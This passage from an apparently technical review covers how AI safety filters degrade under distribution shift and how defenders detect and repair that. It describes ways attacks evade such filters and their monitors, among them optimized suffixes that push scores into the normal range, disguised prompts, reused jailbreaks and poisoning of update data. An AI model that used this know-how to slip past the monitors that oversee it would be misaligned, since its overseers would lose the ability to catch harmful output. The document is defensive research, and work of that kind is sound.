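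None of these comparisons tested a new labelling rule, but changes in p(y|x) are common in tables of records about people and events. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained models on census and traffic data from one place or year and tested them on another. They used the method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* to divide each loss of accuracy between changes in p(x) and changes in p(y|x). In at least 80% of the 169 cases where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, changes in p(y|x) accounted for most of the loss. These divisions are estimates. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) warns that nobody can measure the true shifts from a finite sample.

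The type of shift affected how well a model's accuracy on old data predicted its accuracy on new data. Liu and colleagues created an artificial covariate shift from younger to older people, and differences in accuracy on the old data explained 84% of the variation between models on the new data. Those differences explained only 19% in a move from California to Puerto Rico, where a change in p(y|x) caused 89% of the performance loss. But the ranking of methods also changed from one concept shift to another, so knowing that p(y|x) had changed did not identify the best method.

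*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in August 2025), an expanded version of the study, covers 45 methods. Methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones, and the choice of underlying model and its settings mattered more. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) also found the same winner under both types of shift. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, beat the neural network TabPFN v2, though by less under covariate shift.

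Liu and colleagues think p(y|x) changes so often in tabular data because important variables are missing. They expect fewer such changes in text, where the words usually contain what a model needs to predict the label. A safety filter is an exception when its policy changes, because the policy is a variable missing from the text. Liu and colleagues suggest recording the missing variable or collecting more data from the new setting. For a filter, this means supplying the policy as an input or labelling new examples.

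### When covariate shift is not enough to learn from

Even in theory, covariate shift alone doesn't guarantee that a classifier trained on old data will work on new data. If the old and new inputs don't overlap, the classifier can fit the old data perfectly and still be wrong on every new input, like the filter in the earlier example that flagged alarming words. According to *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), the amount of change in p(y|x) is also ill-defined without overlap.

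*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) describes pairs of tasks that look identical in the training data. Reweighting the old examples to match the new inputs greatly improves the result on one task but badly damages it on the other.

Reweighting can mislead, as in the earlier example of a filter that represents every encoded prompt as "unreadable". Attackers raised the harmful share of these prompts from 1% to 34%, but reweighting counts each old encoded prompt, harmful or harmless, about one and a half times, so the estimate stays at 1%.

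Overlap is not sufficient either if the defender ignores the new inputs. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) states a theorem about learners that must choose from a fixed set of classifiers. Without a sample of new inputs, no amount of old data guarantees that such a learner will find a good classifier, even if every input is at least half as likely in the old data as in the new. The set may contain no classifier that is right everywhere, so the learner needs to know where the new inputs fall.

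Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that the amount of data needed for domain adaptation can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. This would happen, for example, to a learner that could use an old label only when exactly the same text turned up again. Two samples of 1,000 texts, drawn uniformly at random from a million possible texts, have about one text in common. With a trillion possible texts, each sample would need a million texts to have the same overlap. Ben-David and Urner also found settings where most of the data can be unlabelled new inputs, which helps defenders because they usually have far more traffic than labels.

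*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) discusses conditions that make learning easier. One is that no kind of input is vastly rarer in the old data than in the new. Welsh account questions in the earlier example went from 1.2% of traffic to 12%, a ratio of 0.1, so the old data still contains some examples to learn from. Another condition is that inputs with the same label form clusters with gaps between them. Raw text often violates this condition, because a harmful request and a harmless one may differ by a single word.

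Adapting a classifier without labels can also go wrong when the shift is covariate. Lee and colleagues adjusted classifiers to make more confident predictions on corrupted images. Adjusting only the first layer raised accuracy on one dataset from 67.8% to 75.4%, but adjusting the whole network on another dataset reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran a method of this kind five times on blurred photographs, changing only the random seed. The classifier ended up almost equally confident each time, but its accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, so comparing confidence would not have revealed the better runs.

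### Five predictions for safety filters

The definitions of covariate shift and concept shift, together with these results, lead to five predictions. Three of them, about unlabelled traffic, reweighting and the need for new labels, depend almost entirely on what information the data contain. The other two, about self-training (retraining a filter on labels it assigned itself) and where to repair a filter, also depend on how the filter learns, so experiments are more likely to contradict them.

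1. Unlabelled traffic reveals new wording but not a new rule. Traffic without labels is a sample from p(x), which new wording changes. A new rule changes only p(y|x), so traffic from before and after it can look exactly the same, unless users hear about the rule and change what they send.

2. Reweighting old data works only with overlap. The method multiplies the weight of each old example by p_new(x)/p_old(x), so each Welsh account question in the earlier example would count ten times. If the old data contained no Welsh, there would be nothing to multiply.

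3. Self-training follows gradual rewording but entrenches an old rule. If the wording changes in small steps, the filter labels most new prompts correctly at each step and can learn the next step from them. After a rule change, it gives the old label to the very texts whose labels have changed, and then trains on those mistakes.

4. A new rule requires new labels or new rule text. The old labels and the unlabelled traffic could be the same whichever new policy a company adopted, so they cannot show which one it chose. González and colleagues make the general point that changes in a concept are "external to the learning procedure".

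5. Repairs to input processing help with disguise, and repairs to the decision stage help with rules. If a disguise preserves the request, undoing it gives the decision stage a text that it can already label correctly. After a rule change, the filter can read the text as well as before, so only the step from features to label has to change, provided that the features contain the distinction the new rule depends on.

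## Detecting a shift without labels

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 prompts on Monday, 300 of them about a subject its policy allows. Overnight, the company forbids the subject. On Tuesday the same 10,000 prompts arrive, and the filter, which nobody has retrained, gives each one the same score as before.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Violating prompts | 500 | 800 |
| Violating prompts that the filter flags | 450 | 450 |
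| Violating prompts that it misses | 50 | 350 |
| Allowed prompts that it flags by mistake | 50 | 50 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 56% |
| Share of all prompts that it gets wrong | 1% | 4% |

The filter now makes four times as many mistakes, but every row of the table depends on labels. A defender without labels has only the texts and what can be calculated from them, such as scores and embeddings. The texts are the same on both days, so these calculations give the same results.

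Real users would send different prompts on Tuesday, but they would come from the same distribution. A test that raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days would therefore have the same 1% chance of raising an alarm on the day the rule changes. More traffic or a better embedding model would not improve that chance. If the 300 prompts had instead been harmful requests disguised in a new way, the texts would have changed, and a test could have detected the change.

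Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran this comparison on 1.37 million loans. A model trained on loans from 2008 predicted defaults in the following ten years, while four monitors tracked its inputs, scores and confidence. Adding noise to the borrowers' details changed the monitors' readings, but flipping the labels of up to 25% of the loans did not change them at all. As Solozobov acknowledges, this was inevitable because the monitors never receive the labels. The experiment therefore checks that the code works but adds no evidence for the argument above.

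Research on data streams distinguishes "virtual drift", a change in p(x), from "real drift", a change in p(y|x) (*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, 2023). *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that, without labels, a detector can find virtual drift or a mixture of the two, but not real drift alone. Label-free methods for detecting real drift therefore assume that the two often occur together, according to *Time to Retrain?* (2024). This assumption is weak for safety policies because a company can change a rule while its users' behavior stays the same. If users hear about the new rule and change what they ask, the detector may raise an alarm, but it would be detecting their reaction, possibly weeks after the rule changed.

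### One set of traffic, two explanations

Unlabelled traffic can show that the inputs have changed without showing which type of shift occurred. Suppose a filter sorts prompts into "alarming" and "bland". In the training month, 1,000 of 10,000 prompts were alarming. Of these, 700 were violating, as were 300 of the 9,000 bland prompts. This month, 2,000 prompts are alarming and 8,000 are bland.

| | Training month | If this is covariate shift | If this is label shift |
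|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming prompts / violating | 1,000 / 700 | 2,000 / 1,400 | 2,000 / 1,750 |
| Bland prompts / violating | 9,000 / 300 | 8,000 / 267 | 8,000 / 750 |
| All violating prompts | 1,000 | 1,667 | 2,500 |

Under covariate shift, 70% of alarming prompts are still violating, whereas under label shift, 70% of violating prompts are still alarming. Label shift fits the traffic only if there are 2,500 violating prompts. Both explanations match the unlabelled counts exactly, but a filter that flags the alarming prompts misses 267 violations under covariate shift and 750 under label shift.

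Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, calls estimating the new class frequencies "ill-posed" unless the analyst restricts which changes are possible. Factorizable joint shift, a broader assumption that includes both types, is not restrictive enough, because many different class frequencies can fit the same traffic. In this example, 70% of alarming prompts are violating under one explanation and 87.5% under the other, so labelling 100 alarming prompts would usually be enough to show which explanation is right, provided that one of them is.

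### Comparing scores

A common way to monitor a filter is to test whether its recent scores have the same distribution as its old ones, for example with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test.

1. Collect scores from a period of normal traffic and keep them as a fixed reference.
2. Keep a sliding window of the latest scores, say 100, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives.
3. For every possible score s, find the share of scores at or below s in the window and in the reference. The largest difference between the two shares is the statistic D.
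4. Raise an alarm when D passes a threshold.

If 92% of the reference scores are at or below 0.1 but only 65% of the recent ones are, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is at least 0.27. For a single comparison of two sets of n scores, the usual threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.19 for n = 100. A monitor that repeats the comparison after every prompt has many more chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a higher threshold.

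In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Jun Wen Leong set the threshold by running 50 streams of normal traffic through the detector, recording the highest D in each, and taking the 97th percentile of these values. In one test with a window of 100, the threshold was 0.292.

The threshold limits how small a change the test can detect. If a share m of the window comes from a new kind of traffic, the expected difference at any score is at most m, even if the filter scores the new prompts completely differently. A threshold of 0.292 therefore requires about 29 new prompts among the last 100, apart from chance variation. Using 500 reference scores instead of 100 lowered Leong's threshold to 0.187. When new prompts gradually rose to 30% of traffic, the detector with 100 reference scores caught the change in 4 of 10 streams, and the detector with 500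 caught it in all 10.

Monitoring of this kind is older than language-model filters. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting shifts in the inputs to image classifiers by reducing each image to a few numbers and testing whether the new numbers differed from the old. The best method overall applied a KS test to each of the classifier's own output probabilities, which is convenient because a deployed classifier already produces them. With 1,000 images, this method detected a shift 84% of the time when it affected every image and 54% of the time when it affected only 10% of them.

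Rabanser and colleagues explicitly did not offer the method as a defence against worst-case attacks. Many different inputs can produce the same output, so the inputs can change without changing the distribution of outputs.

### Comparing embeddings

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares embeddings, which keep much more of the text than a single score does. It begins with a measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b:

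k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls, and a common choice is the median distance between embeddings in the sample. The detector then averages the similarity over pairs within the reference, pairs within the window, and pairs with one member from each:

MMD² = average within the reference + average within the window − 2 × average across the two

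If old and new prompts come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is near zero. If the averages are 0.6 within the reference, 0.7 within the window and 0.5 across the two, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.3. To judge whether a value is unusually large, the detector repeatedly splits the embeddings into two random groups and records how large MMD² gets by chance.

MMD can detect a change that does not affect the filter's scores, such as a disguised harmful request that the filter scores as low as ordinary chat. Like the KS test, it cannot detect a new rule about what counts as harmful. It can also raise a false alarm if a developer updates the model that produces the embeddings.

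Leong tested MMD on 120 streams with three kinds of shift, and it detected every shift at the first opportunity. The false alarm rate was 0% to 10%, depending on the filter, in samples of only 30 windows each. But every window Leong tested after the change contained only new prompts, which is the easiest case to detect.

### How quickly four filters' monitors raised an alarm

Leong's main experiment, from a June 2026 paper that was on its corrected version by October, used the KS test on scores. It covered four filters: two small ones based on the language model DeBERTa, one of them called Text-Moderation, and two much larger ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from one of five collections:

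- harmful prompts that a language model had paraphrased
- prompts in Singlish, which mixes English with other languages spoken in Singapore
- harmful content within long, otherwise harmless conversations
- jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful prompts with optimized suffixes, strings of text that an algorithm had chosen to lower a filter's score

With 20 random orderings and windows of 100 and 200 scores, this made 800 runs. A run counted as a success only if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream with no change set off no alarm. The monitor succeeded in 694 runs, or 86.8%. All 800 shifted streams eventually set off an alarm, so the 106 failures were all due to premature or false alarms.

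With a window of 100 prompts, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the shift, when about 40% of the window was new. The table gives the average delay in prompts for both window sizes combined.

| New prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long conversation | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
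| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Optimized suffix | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

Paraphrases took more than twice as long to detect with the two large filters as with DeBERTa, while optimized suffixes took longest with DeBERTa. Using one setting for all filters, or for all kinds of shift, would probably work poorly for some combinations of filter and shift.

It is unclear how much the pairing of filter and shift affects detection delay. Leong attributed 18.6% of the variance in delay to the pairing, beyond the separate effects of filter and shift, but excluded the 106 failed runs. Assigning long delays to those runs reduced the share to between 2% and 3%. Leong accepts neither figure as the true share, because the failed runs were false alarms, not slow detections.

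The long-conversation row has a more basic problem. The software cut each text to 1,000 characters, so the filters received only the harmless part of 200 of the 300 examples, and their monitors were detecting long conversations.

The experiment also changed the class mix along with the wording, because the streams went from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. A filter that recognized every harmful prompt would therefore have set off the alarm fastest. If a filter scored all the paraphrases at 0.95, the monitor would raise an alarm about an attack that the filter was already blocking. The monitor would raise no alarm if the filter scored them at 0.02, the same as ordinary chat, and let every harmful prompt through.

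Leong found something close to the second case. In a separate test, Leong took 22 prompts whose optimized suffixes had made DeBERTa score harmful requests as safe, and added them to a stream. DeBERTa's own monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs, although a second filter that the attack had not targeted sometimes reacted. The sample is small, and the runs reused the same 22 prompts, but this is the result the KS test should give when an attack moves scores into the normal range. A score monitor that raises no alarm is therefore weak evidence that no attack is succeeding.

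### Mixed traffic and rare attacks

Leong's false alarm rates, from 2.0% to 9.5% per control stream, came from harmless prompts in a single dataset. Production traffic also includes code, fiction and long conversations, which get slightly different scores even when they are all safe. On a mixture of five sources, the false alarm rate of DeBERTa's monitor rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Choosing a new threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%, so a defender can avoid most of these false alarms by calibrating on real traffic.

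Even at the lower rate of 2% per 500-prompt control stream, a chatbot that receives a million prompts a day would have about 40 false alarms a day, because it would process 2,000 stretches of that length. The defender can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold or using a longer window, but must accept less sensitivity or a longer delay.

The KS monitor has trouble detecting new kinds of prompts when they are rare. In the main experiment, every prompt after the change was of the new kind. When Leong mixed the new prompts into normal traffic, the monitor detected the change 80% of the time only once they made up about 20% of the total. Jailbreaks are far rarer than that. For comparison, Anthropic's exchange classifier system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

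Other detectors add up small deviations over a long period. One of these, CUSUM, detected a 4% share after about 930 prompts in Leong's simulation. On mixed traffic, however, two runs of what should have been the same test produced false alarm rates of 6.6% and 100%, and Leong could not explain the difference. Monitoring small groups separately may be more promising, though Leong did not test it. An attack that makes up 0.1% of all traffic could make up 30% of encoded prompts, or of prompts from new accounts.

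### What an alarm leaves open

Unless it is a false alarm, an alarm from a score monitor shows only that the scores have changed. Usually the inputs have changed too, but an update to the filter or its underlying model can also change the scores. Rerunning stored prompts through the current system can rule out an update in minutes, because their scores should match the ones on file if the system is unchanged.

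Detecting a shift does not by itself show that the filter has become less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on another. Their detector correctly found a large shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. They also found a statistically significant but harmless difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes slanted differently in the two sets.

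Large samples make such findings almost inevitable. With a million old scores and a million new ones, the formula above gives a threshold of about 0.002, so a difference of about 0.2 percentage points triggers an alarm. Solozobov cites an evaluation of supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice. Solozobov's own monitors classed the loan data as "critical" from 2011 onwards, before any deliberate change.

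One response is to ignore changes that seem unlikely to affect decisions. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposes a method that tracks how inputs are distributed around the classifier's decision boundary, so that changes elsewhere do not set off an alarm. This should save reviewers some work. But the method relies on errors being near the boundary. A filter can also be wrong with high confidence, as the toxicity classifier was when Sahoo and colleagues perturbed its embeddings.

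The other response is to label some of the new traffic. Label-free detectors easily mistake noise for change, so *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) proposes a two-stage test for cases where labels are expensive. Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then checked the original classifier on the inputs that the second one most confidently identified as new. In their experiments, this approximated the accuracy on new data well, with only one label for every 100 to 1,000 inputs. The method suits a new disguise, because the disguised prompts are likely to be among the unusual ones, but not a new rule, because the 300 newly forbidden prompts look exactly as they did on Monday.

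An alarm also doesn't show who caused the change. A tenfold rise in account questions written in Welsh could mean that the chatbot has become popular in Wales or that attackers have discovered the filter's weakness in Welsh, and the score distribution might look much the same either way. Detectors that learn what safe prompts look like and flag everything else are especially prone to this confusion. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) explains that they can give high anomaly scores to unfamiliar kinds of harmless prompts. Its correction uses labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data. Labels can show whether the new prompts violate the rules, but an investigator would also have to look at the accounts that sent them to find out whether they are a coordinated attack.

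### Evidence of a new rule

Detecting a new rule requires information from outside the traffic, and the easiest source to use is the policy itself. When a company edits a written policy, someone knows the date and wording of the change. From a log of these edits, with a few examples of texts that each one affects, the filter's owner can learn about the shift before any user sends a prompt. The log has to reach the people who maintain the filter, who may work on a different team or at a different company.

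A log misses changes that nobody wrote down, such as reviewers gradually becoming stricter about medical advice while the policy stays the same. To measure this, a company can have reviewers label the same 500 old prompts every few months without seeing the earlier labels. The texts are fixed, so any lasting change in the labels comes from the reviewers or the rule. Some labels will differ by chance, so the company also needs to know how often reviewers reverse their own decisions. If they normally reverse 2%, 10 changes out of 500 are expected, but 25 changes that mostly concern one subject probably indicate a real shift.

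Disagreement between reviewers is a less reliable signal because it can disappear while the filter is still out of date. Suppose half of the reviewers have started applying the new rule. Two reviewers chosen at random will then disagree on about half of the affected prompts. In the opening example, those prompts are 3% of the traffic, so overall disagreement rises by about 1.5 percentage points. Once all the reviewers have switched, disagreement falls back to its old level.

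Appeals and incident reports come from people outside the review team. Users complain mainly about false positives, so a rise in successful appeals can reveal that a rule has loosened but not that one has tightened. When the filter misses newly forbidden content, victims, journalists or the company's own investigators may report it, but only after someone has noticed harm. Neither source can show how often the filter fails, because most affected users never write in. Both can help identify subjects that reviewers should sample.

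Solozobov also recommends tracking the volume of manual reviews and the disagreement between several models. A change in the rules alone cannot alter whether two fixed filters disagree on a given text. Comparing models becomes informative when one of them receives the new policy. Reviewers can then check every text on which it disagrees with the old filter, though some of these disagreements will be the model's own mistakes.

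### How many labels it takes

Safety filters can get labels sooner than the systems that Solozobov studied. A lender may wait one to three years to learn whether a borrower defaults, but a reviewer can label a prompt on the day it arrives.

In the opening example, the rule change raises the filter's error rate from 1% to 4%. If reviewers label 300 randomly chosen prompts under the new policy, they should find about 3 errors if the rate is still 1% and about 12 if it has risen to 4%. Raising an alarm at seven or more errors gives a false alarm about 3% of the time and detects the change about 95% of the time.

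Rarer subjects require many more labels. If only 30 of the 10,000 prompts were on the forbidden subject, the error rate would go from 1% to 1.3%, and detecting the change with similar reliability would take roughly 14,000 labels. A policy log greatly reduces this number, because a reviewer who knows which subject has changed can search for it and label 20 matching prompts. If the filter still allows all of them, it is clearly out of date.

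Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, measured how far machine-made labels can reduce the need for human ones. Their method estimates a model's error rate in two parts:

estimated error = error on the unlabelled inputs according to a machine judge + (error according to people − error according to the judge, both on the inputs that people labelled)

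Suppose a judge examines 1,500 unlabelled prompts and concludes that a filter is wrong on 1% of them. On another 100 prompts, which people also label, the judge finds 1 error and the people find 4. The corrected estimate is 1% + (4% − 1%) = 4%. On average, this correction removes the judge's bias, however bad the judge is. A better judge makes the estimate less noisy, so an alarm can come sooner.

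One of their tests monitored a language model that answered exam-style questions, with one human label and 15 unlabelled questions at each step. At step 200 they introduced questions that were too hard for the model. Its average error passed the permitted limit at step 280, and the method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a method that used only the human labels. Detection therefore took about 500 human labels, about 300 of them after the change, and the machine judge reduced the number of human labels needed by about 30. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the alarm came at around step 450.

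In a similar test on images, a method that used no human labels raised no alarm. Zhang and colleagues used default settings that allow up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a defender who wants a lower risk would need more labels.

Part of the delay comes from averaging the error over the whole period since monitoring began, so 200 good steps mask the bad ones that follow. A defender who knows when a policy changed can restart the average on that date. The defender also needs to update the judge. A judge that still applies the old policy will make the same errors as the filter on all 300 forbidden prompts, and only the human labels will reveal them.

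## Adapting a filter to new wording

When only the wording of prompts changes, reviewers' labels for old prompts are still right, so a defender can try to get more use out of them before paying for new ones. The simplest way is to give some old examples more weight than others.

### Reweighting old examples

Importance weighting is the reweighting by w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x) described earlier.

Suppose role-play prompts rise from 2% to 20% of a chatbot's traffic, and plain prompts fall from 98% to 80%. Each old example is weighted by its kind's new share divided by its old share, so a role-play example gets a weight of 10 and a plain one gets 80/98, or 0.816. The defender has 1,000 labelled prompts from before the change, 20 of them role-play. The filter misclassifies 5 of the role-play prompts and 49 of the plain ones, an error rate of 5.4%. The weighted rate is (5 × 10 + 49 × 0.816) / 1,000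 = 9%. This is a fair estimate for the new traffic if the filter's error rate within each kind of prompt has stayed the same. The defender can also retrain the filter with these weights, so that a mistake on a role-play example counts ten times.

The price is a noisier estimate. One more mistake among the 20 role-play prompts would raise the estimated error rate by a full percentage point. The effective sample size measures this loss:

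(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (20 × 10² + 980 × 0.816²) ≈ 377

The 1,000 old examples are about as informative as 377 examples from the new traffic. If an encoding never appeared in the old traffic, p_old(x) is zero, so the overlap condition fails and the weight is undefined.

The defender has to estimate the weights because real prompts do not come sorted into two kinds. A common method is to train a second classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones. If it was trained on equal numbers of each and assigns an old prompt a 0.8 probability of being new, that prompt's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

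### Weighted conformal prediction

Estimated weights can also help a filter decide when to abstain. Conformal prediction keeps a set of plausible labels for each prompt:

1. Take a calibration set of prompts with known labels. For each one, subtract the probability that the filter gave to the right label from 1. A confident right answer scores near 0 and a confident mistake near 1.
2. Find the threshold q that about 90% of these scores do not exceed.
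3. For a new prompt, work out the score that each label would have if it were right, and keep the labels whose scores do not exceed q.
4. Act on the prompt if exactly one label remains. Otherwise abstain, for example by sending the prompt to a reviewer.

With q at 0.6, if the filter considers a prompt 95% likely to be violating, it keeps only the label "violating", which scores 0.05. At 50%, it keeps both labels and therefore abstains. If old and new prompts come from the same distribution, coverage, the share of new prompts whose kept labels include the right one, will be at least 90% on average.

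A change in wording can break the guarantee. Weighted conformal prediction restores it under covariate shift, if the weights are accurate, by counting each calibration prompt w(x) times in step 2. In the role-play example, the difficult role-play prompts would count ten times, which would raise q and make the filter abstain more often.

Leong tried this on four filters in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, the study that also supplied the detection benchmark. For three of them, estimating the weights failed completely. Each filter's embeddings contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers per prompt, and there were only 300 calibration prompts, so the second classifier could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. It assigned every old prompt a near-zero probability of being new, and all 300 weights fell to Leong's minimum of 0.1. Because the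 weights were equal, the method had almost no effect.

The usual warning sign is a low effective sample size. Here it was about 300 out of 300, which looks ideal but meant that no reweighting had taken place. Leong also ran a control on one of the three filters, Text-Moderation, by randomly splitting prompts from a single source into "old" and "new". The second classifier still separated the halves with 94% accuracy on its training prompts, but it did little better than guessing on others.

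Compressing each embedding to 32 numbers kept 82% to 91% of the variation and made perfect separation impossible. When the new prompts were public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers per embedding, the weights of both filters collapsed again. Leong did not test whether compression restores coverage for other kinds of new prompts.

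These gains are weak evidence about new wording because the labels changed too. Every calibration prompt was harmless, and every new prompt was harmful. Leong also did not measure how often the filters abstained, and a filter that abstained on every prompt by keeping both labels would have 100% coverage.

Even when the method works, it does not make a filter better at detecting disguised requests. Suppose a filter assigns a disguised harmful request a 10% probability of being violating. The label "violating" then scores 0.9 and "allowed" scores 0.1, so any threshold high enough to keep "violating" also keeps "allowed". The filter would abstain instead of allowing the request, and someone else would have to decide.

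### Letting the filter label new prompts

Self-training changes the filter itself. Piet and colleagues tested it on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat. The team checked about 900 of the jailbreaks by hand, and these came mostly from internet forums.

Piet and colleagues reconstructed the other 3,000 using 76 reusable jailbreaks from archived copies of a website where users voted on them. For each day, they drew ten at random, favouring jailbreaks that had many votes or were gaining votes quickly, and combined them with harmful requests. The dataset approximates how jailbreaks spread, but most of it reuses the same 76 texts, which probably makes the changes easier to follow than those in real traffic.

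The team trained a filter, based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, on the first month of data with human labels. Each week, the current filter labelled the new prompts, and the team retrained it on all the data collected so far. For comparison, they left one filter unchanged and retrained another each week with correct labels for every prompt.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the unchanged filter caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period. The self-trained filter caught 99.7%, the same as the filter retrained with correct labels, although it used no human labels after the first month. The unchanged filter's confidence in jailbreaks had declined slowly, so the rewording was gradual enough that self-training should be able to follow it.

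Self-training was much less reliable under other conditions. The table gives true positive rates, in per cent, at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Human-labelled data and model | No retraining | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, whole 3-billion model | 98.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| One week, whole 3-billion model | 98.0 | 97.5 | 99.8 |
| One month, smaller TinyLlama model | 93.5 | 94.6 | 99.7 |
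| One month, final classifier only | 96.4 | 95.6 | 99.9 |

With only a week of human labels to start from, self-training did slightly worse than no retraining, but the result depends on the threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, self-training did better, by 97.3% to 95.5%, though it could not reach a rate of 0.1%. Piet and colleagues ran each of these variations only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

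The last row of the table shows that errors in the filter's own labels limit the method. In that test, the team froze the language model and retrained only the classifier on top of it. Training on correct labels raised the classifier's true positive rate to 99.9%, so the model's features contained the information needed to recognize later jailbreaks. Training on the filter's own labels lowered the rate to 95.6%.

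Retraining only on uncertain prompts to save money did not work either. When the team kept the half of the data that the filter was least sure about, the true positive rate was 97.8%, just below the rate with no retraining. A filter can learn the most from uncertain prompts, but it is also most likely to label them wrongly.

### Sudden changes and active monitoring

Self-training needs a filter that already recognizes most of the new prompts. Piet and colleagues tested a self-trained filter on AutoDAN and GCG, two families of automated attack that were absent from the dataset. It caught 10% of the AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the GCG prompts that had drawn a harmful reply from the model. They did not retrain the filter on these attacks. If they had, it would likely have labeled about 86 of every 100 such GCG prompts as allowed and then learned from those labels.

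For such cases they built a second system, called active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does to a model instead of how it is worded:

1. An automated moderator checks the model's replies, and the system investigates only prompts that drew a harmful one.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt.
3. The system replaces that request with ten known harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, and sends the results to a small test model.
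4. If the replies contain at least five different types of harm, the system classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

Counting the types of harm a prompt produces distinguishes reusable jailbreaks, which make the model answer all kinds of requests, from prompts that work for a single purpose. For example, a long story written to produce violent content may produce violence whatever request the system inserts into it.

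Active monitoring caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply, at a false positive rate of 1%. It needs no training on jailbreaks, and its performance stayed constant over the ten months.

Active monitoring can't block the first successful use of a jailbreak, because it starts only after the model gives a harmful reply. It also depends on the moderator in the first step, which can be wrong or out of date. But it can find examples for the faster filter to learn from. Of the jailbreaks that the self-trained filter missed on the main dataset, 57% had led to a harmful reply, and active monitoring detected three-quarters of those.

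### Learning from one example

One example of a new jailbreak may be enough to update a filter. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this with six jailbreak strategies. They took one successful example of each and had a language model generate up to 1,000 variants that applied the same strategy to other harmful requests. They then trained Llama Guard 2 on the variants and harmless prompts.

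The retrained filter cut the success rate of new attacks that used the same six strategies by 99.6%. It also cut the success rate of modified versions it had not seen, such as a cipher attack with a different code, by 93.6%. The average attack success rate across both tests was 12% without the generated variants and about 1.3% with the full set.

The language model's variants create overlap around a single example, and they can reuse that example's label as long as they preserve the harmful requests. If the model garbles some requests, those variants are still labeled harmful, and the filter learns to block harmless text.

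Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules for the new jailbreaks. Given one example of each strategy, the model wrote rules that cut the success rate of those strategies more than 15-fold, but the rules did much worse than the retrained filter on modified versions. Such rules can match only a prompt's text, while a retrained language model can also learn what the variants have in common.

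The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. The test favoured the filter, though, because the harmless prompts in both the test and the training data came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues also warn that the approach is less suitable where a single harmful answer can do great damage, since an attack has to succeed before the defender can respond.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) note in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic has adopted rapid response for its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. They also show that attackers can corrupt the update process, so defenders have to check the generated examples before training on them.

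### Updating on unfamiliar prompts

Rapid response needs a way to find the first example. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, combined the search and the update in one small filter, which they built with the toll-road company Transurban. The filter computes an embedding f(x) for each prompt and measures its distance from the average embedding μ of the safe training prompts, and likewise for the unsafe ones:

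d(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ))

Σ describes how much the training embeddings vary in each direction, so a difference counts for more in a direction where they vary little. The filter treats the prompt as unfamiliar and updates itself if the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, which is set so that 99% of training prompts fall below it.

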